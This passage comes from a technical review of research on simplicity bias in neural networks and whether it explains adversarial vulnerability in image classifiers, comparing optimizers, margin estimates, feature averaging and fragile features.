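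On MNIST-CIFAR, 14 per cent is still far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the network trained with Adam mostly followed the digit. Its inner layers represented the photograph better than those of the network trained with SGD. With a retrained last layer, worst-group accuracy was 84.7 per cent for Adam and 71.0 per cent for SGD.

### Why did Adam change nothing on the slab data?

In 2020, Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam ignored the slabs as completely as those trained with SGD. Several differences between the two sets of experiments might explain this.

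In LMS-7 and MS-(5,7), the datasets in the 2020 comparison, the simplest coordinate always predicts the label correctly. The network can fit every example with it, and training stops before another feature is needed. In the Gaussian data, by contrast, the linear rule misclassifies about 0.6 per cent of points, so the network still has something to learn.

The MNIST-CIFAR results fit the same explanation. Adam's advantage in the network's own predictions almost disappears when the digit agrees with the label 99 per cent of the time instead of 95. The results on the crescents fit it too, since Adam did not help once a flat boundary could separate them. The explanation also fits Yunis's finding that Muon did not make networks use the photograph when the digit always agreed with the label.

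The coloured patches are an exception, because they match the label in every training image. But even the network trained with SGD classified two thirds of the swapped images correctly, so the digits were probably easy enough to learn alongside the patch.

Adam adjusts each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates used for the inputs. In the Gaussian data, the slab has its own input coordinate, and a sign step moves its weight as far as the linear feature's weight. In the slab data, a random rotation spreads every feature over all 50 inputs.

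If a unit's gradient on the rotated data points almost entirely along the linear feature, a sign step moves the weights about nine times as far along that feature as along a typical slab. The direction of the small movement along the slab depends on the rotation, not on how the slab relates to the label. Rotation could therefore remove most of the advantage that the theorem describes. But rotation cannot be the only explanation for Adam's failures, because Adam also failed on the crescents, whose simple feature lies along an axis.

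A 3-slab needs only the V-shaped function $|x_2|$, which two units can supply, one pointing up and the other down. The theorems do not cover features with more thresholds, such as a 5-slab or 7-slab, which need bends at several specific places.

**Starting weights.** The theorem about sign gradient descent requires small starting weights, and the Gaussian experiments used a scale of 0.001 or 0.01. The 2020 experiments with different starting scales went no lower than a tenth of the usual size. But on the Boolean task, Adam beat SGD with ordinary starting weights and with weights 10 or 100 times smaller, so the starting scale probably isn't what explains Adam's advantage there.

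The Gaussian experiments set both momentum parameters to 0.9999 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999. Vasudeva and colleagues say that other values give similar results, and their theory for clusters with no spread covers momentum parameters of zero and near 1.

The experiments used a step size of 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam, and computed each step from the full dataset. With random batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary was less bent than with full batches, but still more bent than SGD's. Random batches might weaken the effect without removing it.

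The reliability of the simple feature has the most direct support, since it varies within a single experiment while the network and the training recipe stay the same. Two runs would test it and the rotation hypothesis separately:

- Adam on Noisy LMS-7, where the linear coordinate is right 95 per cent of the time. The 2020 hyperparameter search on this dataset varied only the settings of SGD.
- Adam on LMS-7 without the rotation.

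Theory about the end of training cannot determine which boundary a network reaches, because that depends on the path it takes during training. Vasudeva and colleagues note that if the clusters had sharp edges, both the flat and the bent boundary would be KKT points of the margin problem, whether it uses the norm associated with gradient descent or with sign gradient descent.

### Changing the starting weights

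If the margin depends on the path training takes, a different starting point could widen it. Shah and colleagues saw a partial effect of this kind in the networks that started out using the slabs, but they measured it by randomizing features rather than by the distance to the decision boundary.

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, estimated the distance to the decision boundary. Their checkerboard dataset has two classes of Gaussian clusters in the plane. One feature separates the classes with a single straight line, and the other needs $n-1$ linear pieces for $n$ clusters.

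When trained on the checkerboard from ordinary random weights, the network learned a nearly straight boundary with a narrow margin. When trained first on a different dataset, chosen to encourage a wide margin, and then on the checkerboard, it learned a less linear boundary farther from the data. Gradient descent can therefore reach the boundary with the wider margin if it starts close enough to it.

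Their estimate of the margin uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights:

1. Find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. In their experiments, moving the weights this way shifts the part of the boundary closest to the data.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. Pick the two examples whose gradients point most strongly along this direction and against it.
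3. Adjust an artificial input until its own gradient lines up with the direction as closely as possible. Such an input lies on the boundary or near it.
4. Measure the $\ell_2$ distance from this input to each of the two examples and take the smaller one.

If the artificial input is exactly on the boundary, the estimate is an upper limit on the margin, because another part of the boundary may be closer. In two dimensions, where the boundary can be plotted, the estimate correctly identified the network with the wider margin. Sabanayagam and colleagues show the estimates in a figure but don't state their values in the text.

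They also measure how complex a boundary is by the number of directions in weight space needed to describe it. This number was nearly the same for both networks, although one boundary was visibly less linear. This suggests that the wide-margin network's boundary is hard to reach from random weights rather than hard to represent.

When Sabanayagam and colleagues started training from weights that had been fitted to random labels, the networks ended with much more complex boundaries and generalized worse. For earlier training to help, it has to favour the right complexity, and in the checkerboard experiment the experimenters already knew what a wide-margin boundary looked like.

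For photographs nobody has that knowledge, and the nearest substitute is pretraining on a large and varied dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network pretrained this way in their Waterbirds experiment, but they measured accuracy only on unperturbed images, so their results don't show whether pretraining also moves the boundary away from the data.

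## Does simplicity bias explain adversarial examples on real images?

The clearest links between simplicity bias and small margins come from datasets that researchers designed. Two of the four reviewers of Shah and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 submission made the reliance on such datasets their main objection.

One reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a learner with a simplicity bias fails. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does best on every possible dataset. The slab datasets therefore matter only if real data resemble them. The reviewer found MNIST-CIFAR more realistic but insufficient by itself, and called the claim that simplicity bias causes fragility on other datasets "a large leap of faith with no support". A second reviewer objected to the repeated use of the word "explains". A third asked whether the loss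 function, rather than gradient descent, was responsible.

In their reply, Shah and colleagues narrowed the claim. They wrote that simplicity bias contributes to adversarial vulnerability "jointly, but not exclusively", and promised to state that their results hold for the datasets they proposed. They also argued that the slab datasets were meant to capture a mixture of features found in real data, and are not arbitrary worst cases. Earlier work on real data had found that networks rely on syntactic cues instead of meaning, and on fragile patterns alongside robust ones.

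The first reviewer raised the score by a point and called the argument for realism helpful but not decisive. The second lowered it by a point because the reply had not adequately addressed the overclaiming.

The reply makes it plausible that photographs contain features that differ in simplicity and reliability. But ignoring a feature greatly reduces the margin only if the classes lie far enough apart along that feature, and the reply gives no evidence that they do.

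### Networks that depend on a few directions

Morwani and colleagues looked for simplicity bias on Imagenette and Waterbirds without naming any features in advance. As in their ensemble experiments, they trained a small network on the 2,048 output features of a frozen ResNet-50. They tested how much its predictions depend on the few directions that dominate its first-layer weights. For each test example, they replaced the component along either these directions or all the others with the same component of another example.

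| Dataset | Main directions | Accuracy | Accuracy, other directions replaced | Accuracy, main directions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Every value in the last column is close to chance. The Waterbirds figure, 62.5 per cent, is what unrelated predictions would score if three quarters of the examples belonged to one class. Each network's predictions therefore depend almost entirely on one to ten of the 2,048 directions. Morwani and colleagues also report that a separate network trained on the remaining directions reaches high accuracy, so the first network leaves useful information unused.

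The dependence is only partial. Replacing the other directions changed the scores by 25 to 34 per cent on average, although it rarely changed the predicted class. When training started from larger weights, the first layer did not concentrate on a few directions, and the group had to use optimization to find a suitable subspace. On ten-class Imagenette, the group found 15 directions this way, and replacing the rest lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 68.3 per cent.

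These results do not imply a small margin, because every linear classifier for two classes depends on a single direction, including those with large margins. For example, if each of 100 coordinates equals the label, the classifier that adds them up depends only on their sum but has the largest possible $\ell_2$ margin. The size of the margin depends on how far apart the classes lie along the chosen direction compared with other directions, which the experiment did not measure.

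The result is also less surprising because the frozen ResNet-50 was pretrained on the Imagenette classes, among others, so its features already allowed a linear layer to separate those classes. As in the ensemble experiments, distances between these features are not distances between images.

### Changing the strength of the bias

A more direct test is to strengthen or weaken the bias and attack the resulting networks. Chang and colleagues did this with three CLIP image models, two ResNets and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

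In the ResNets, they replaced each ReLU with a function that equals the ReLU at $\beta = 1$ and becomes smoother as $\beta$ decreases. In the transformer, they multiplied the learned scale of every normalization layer by a factor; larger factors make the network's function more complex. They then trained each version for ten passes through CIFAR-10 and confirmed the effect with their ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity, listed as the bias ratio in the table below.

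They ran five attacks on 5,000 images per network. Four use gradients and had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03: PGD; FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient; BIM, which takes many smaller steps; and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. The fifth, Pixle, rearranges pixels and uses only the network's scores. The table gives accuracy under four of the five attacks.

| Network | Bias ratio | PGD | MI-FGSM | BIM | Pixle |
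|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 1.59 | 41.2% | 27.5% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, $\beta = 0.7$ | 2.39 | 26.6% | 17.7% | 86.3% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-101, ReLU | 0.57 | 33.9% | 29.5% | 90.3% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-101, $\beta = 0.7$ | 0.85 | 22.7% | 18.0% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.5 | 2.64 | 32.5% | 20.9% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.0 | 3.18 | 21.7% | 16.7% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
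| ViT-B/16, factor 0.9 | 3.31 | 17.3% | 13.5% | 80.4% | 90.6% |

Within each architecture, the version with the strongest bias did worse than the version with the weakest bias under every attack shown here except Pixle. Shah and colleagues would expect this loss of robustness. Accuracy on unperturbed images barely changed, so the models did not get worse in general. However, slight smoothing ($\beta = 0.9$) made ResNet-101 more robust to all four gradient-based attacks.

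Under the Pixle attack, a stronger bias sometimes helped, but the gains were small. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 17.8 per cent at $\beta = 0.9$, then fell to 3.6 per cent at 0.7. ResNet-101 gained 0.25 points at 0.8, which is within sampling error for 5,000 images. Architecture mattered far more, since the transformer kept about 91 per cent accuracy and the ResNets less than 20.

The table also gives reason to doubt that these accuracies track the margin. PGD and BIM are nearly the same algorithm, yet on the same network with the same budget, PGD left 41 per cent accuracy and BIM left 88. BIM must have stopped far short of the worst perturbation, probably because its steps were too few or too small.

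The PGD attack may also have been weak. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran 100 PGD steps against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and reduced its accuracy to 0.7 per cent at a smaller budget of 5/255 (about 0.02). CLIP's pretraining could account for part of the difference.

If the attacks are not strong enough, a change in accuracy may not come from a change in the boundary. A smoother network has smoother gradients, which can help an attack find a boundary that was just as close before. Pixle avoids this problem, but it rearranges pixels, which can change individual values a lot, so it does not measure the distance to the boundary either. Chang and colleagues did not estimate margins.

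Shah and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same simple feature. Perturbations that Chang and colleagues computed on the most strongly biased ResNets did transfer better, but only by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also blamed simplicity bias for errors on unfamiliar data, but a stronger bias raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, from 90.2 to 92.3 per cent.

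The intervention changes a network's preference for coarse image content, but the original claim is about the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. Chang and colleagues caution that simplicity bias is only one of a network's inductive biases, so two networks that differ in it may perform equally well.

### Networks that use every feature but merge them

A network can also have a small margin without ignoring any feature. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data made of $k$ clusters, whose centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt d$. Each cluster belongs to the positive or the negative class, and each example is one centre plus Gaussian noise.

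They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, starting from small weights. They proved that, after a finite number of gradient descent steps, all units with a positive output weight point towards the average of the positive centres, and all the others towards the average of the negative ones. Up to scale, the network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big),$$

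where $J_+$ and $J_-$ list the positive and negative clusters.

This function classifies almost every unperturbed example correctly. At a positive centre the score is $d$. An attacker can subtract a little of every positive centre and add a little of every negative one. A perturbation of length $t$ in this direction lowers the score by $t\sqrt{kd}$, so it reaches the boundary at $t = \sqrt{d/k}$. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre has a boundary $\sqrt{d/2}$ from every centre, regardless of the number of clusters. These are the distances for $d = 3{,}072$:

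| Clusters | Merged features | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 39.2 |

In the earlier examples, adding up features widened the margin because each input contained all of them. In the cluster data, each input contains only one. The other terms in the sum contribute nothing to its score, but an attacker can still use them to change it. Photographs probably contain both kinds of feature. A swan's colour and shape occur together, but a class of vehicles might include cars and trucks, and no vehicle is both.

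The test used by Morwani and colleagues would classify a network that merges its features as having simplicity bias. The network's score depends only on the projections onto the two averages. After removing these two directions, the clusters still have different centres, so a separate nonlinear network could tell the classes apart. The test therefore cannot distinguish an ignored feature from a merged one. The merged direction is also the simplest feature by the count of linear pieces, since one nearly flat boundary separates the classes along it. Li and colleagues regard feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias.

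### Labels for the merged features

If merging features causes the small margin, training that encourages the network to keep them separate should make it more robust. Li and colleagues prove this for a network trained to predict the cluster instead of the class. Gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations up to length $\sqrt d/10$, which does not shrink as the number of clusters grows.

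The guarantee has loose constants. The length $\sqrt d/10$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters, and the proofs require $d$ to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters. Training on cluster labels also does not force the network to separate the features. Li and colleagues construct another network that classifies every cluster correctly but still combines the centres of clusters in the same class, and it is fragile. Gradient descent does not find this solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness in this case.

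They tested the idea on photographs with a ResNet-18, splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one network to predict only the group and another to predict all ten classes, then combined the second network's class scores to choose a group. The network trained on ten classes stayed more accurate under PGD attacks of increasing $\ell_2$ size. They found the same on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on both datasets.

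To check whether the networks merged features, they replaced the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 with a small trainable network. They used each class's average activation as its feature. With two labels, the weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in a group. With ten labels, each set of weights pointed towards its own class.

This check has an advantage because the pretrained network had already learned to separate the ten classes. The attack results don't depend on that, since Li and colleagues trained those networks from scratch. However, more labels may also make a network learn features it would otherwise ignore. A simple cue may be enough to recognize an animal, while telling a cat from a dog requires more. The gain in robustness is therefore compatible with both merging and neglect.

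Ten labels are also far from sufficient. The ResNet-50 that fell to 0.7 per cent accuracy in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues had trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network might still merge features within a class, such as those of different kinds of truck, but testing this would require finer labels.

### Fragile features and blind spots

The most widely accepted account of adversarial examples blames the features themselves. In 2019, Ilyas and others proposed that data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A feature $\phi$ gives a value for each class, and $\phi_y(x)$ is its value for the correct one. It is useful if this value is high on average, and robustly useful if

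$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \phi_y(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$, where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Nothing in the definition requires it to be simple.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the best-known experiment supporting this account. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Most of the images look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on them still classified 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

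Some adversarial perturbations contain almost nothing that helps a network classify ordinary images. Using a method devised by Preetum Nakkiran, the group computed perturbations that fooled one network but not several others trained in the same way. A network trained on the perturbed images reached only 11.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 10. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs and describe them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Slight rotations, crops and colour changes returned about 86 per cent of these images to their correct class, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class 95 per cent of the time.

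To see how common the bugs are, they trained four more networks from different random starts and compared their average output before and after each perturbation. They divided the change by the typical difference between two unperturbed images of the classes involved. A value near 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 means it affects only the attacked network. Values below 0.1 count as bugs in the table.

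| Training (CIFAR-10) | Attack size | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest successful perturbations are thus often bugs. The margin depends only on the nearest part of the boundary, and for many images close to the boundary, that part seems to be an irregularity of one network. Simplicity bias cannot easily explain such an irregularity, because a simple feature that every network learns should produce perturbations that fool them all. At 8/255, however, almost all successful attacks on the ordinary network also change the other networks' outputs.

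Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum. The measure assumes that networks from different random starts learn similar boundaries, which may not hold for every architecture.

### A distance along shared features

The same study comes closest to measuring a margin along chosen directions in image networks. Crawford and colleagues used the gradients of the other four networks to search for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. This search favours directions that all the networks use and avoids the blind spots of the attacked one. It gives an upper limit on the true margin. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small region around the current weights.

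| Training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | SVHN, $\ell_2$ | SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.013 | 0.65 | 0.021 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 | 1.03 | 0.045 |

SAM made bugs rarer and raised accuracy under the weakest attack on CIFAR-10 from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent, but it did not increase the distance along the shared directions. Adversarial training increased that distance fourfold on CIFAR-10. The two methods therefore seem to correct different weaknesses.

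The ordinary network's $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.013 is about an eighth of the margin that the spacing of the CIFAR-10 training images allows, although a classifier that reached this margin by copying the label of the nearest training image would do poorly on new images. The comparison does not show whether the ordinary network's margin is smaller because it ignores features, merges them or uses fragile ones.

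Another experiment suggests that the fragile features are not simply a property of the dataset. The group altered the CIFAR-10 training images to reproduce the internal activations of an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under attacks of size 3/255, the new network kept 42.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.7 per cent for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent. Most successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the responses of similar networks, so the new network had gone back to using fragile features.

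Ordinary training can evidently find fragile features even in images made from robust features. This is consistent with the idea that training is biased toward certain features. But Crawford and colleagues did not measure how simple the recovered features were, so the bias may not be toward simplicity.

### Does a robust classifier have to be complex?

Some researchers argue that a wide margin requires a more complicated function than ordinary accuracy does. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 construction that makes this precise. Exponentially many positive points lie slightly above a flat surface, and exponentially many negative points slightly below it. The flat surface classifies all of them correctly but passes close to each one. A robust boundary has to bend around the points individually, and the set of functions that can do this has an exponentially larger VC dimension, which is the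 largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way.

If photographs were like this, a network would be fragile because it was too small, and changing the optimizer would not help. The cluster data are different. A network with one ReLU unit per cluster withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/3$, but gradient descent does not find it. The slab datasets also allow robust networks of moderate size.

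Chang and colleagues interpret their transformer results as support for the idea that complexity helps, and the results fit that idea. But their more complex transformers had the same number of weights as the simpler ones, so the gain did not come from a larger network. Adversarially training networks of increasing width on the same photographs would show whether size limits the margin. On AdvMS-(5,7), extra width helped only up to a point.

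### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Each account predicts a different remedy for a small margin.

| Account | Direction of the shortest perturbation | What should lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored features | Along the simple feature that all the networks use | Making the network use the neglected features |
| Merged features | Along an average of many features | Labels that distinguish the features |
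| Non-robust features | Along any predictive but fragile pattern | Perturbed training images |
| Adversarial bugs | Different for each trained network | SAM, or averaging several networks |
| Insufficient complexity | No particular direction | A larger network, trained against attacks |

A test would need photographs in which the features are known. Images with annotated parts, such as the head, legs and background of an animal, could serve this purpose. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which part annotations made object classifiers more robust. The experiment could run as follows:

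1. Train several networks in the ordinary way. Exchange one part at a time between images of different classes and record how much each network's score changes. An ignored part leaves the score unchanged, while a merged part shifts it.
2. For each image, find the shortest perturbation anywhere in the image, the shortest one confined to each part, and the shortest one that follows the gradients of the other networks. Include an attack that does not use gradients.
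3. Retrain the networks with the dominant part exchanged at random in some of the training images, so that they have to learn the neglected parts as well. Train other copies with part labels, with SAM and with more units.
4. Repeat the measurements on unaltered images, comparing only networks with similar clean accuracy.

If the margin is small because the networks neglect some parts, step 3 should increase it when they start to use more parts. If two parts would each give the same margin alone, the geometry predicts that a network combining them will have an $\ell_2$ margin up to 41 per cent larger and the same $\ell_\infty$ margin.
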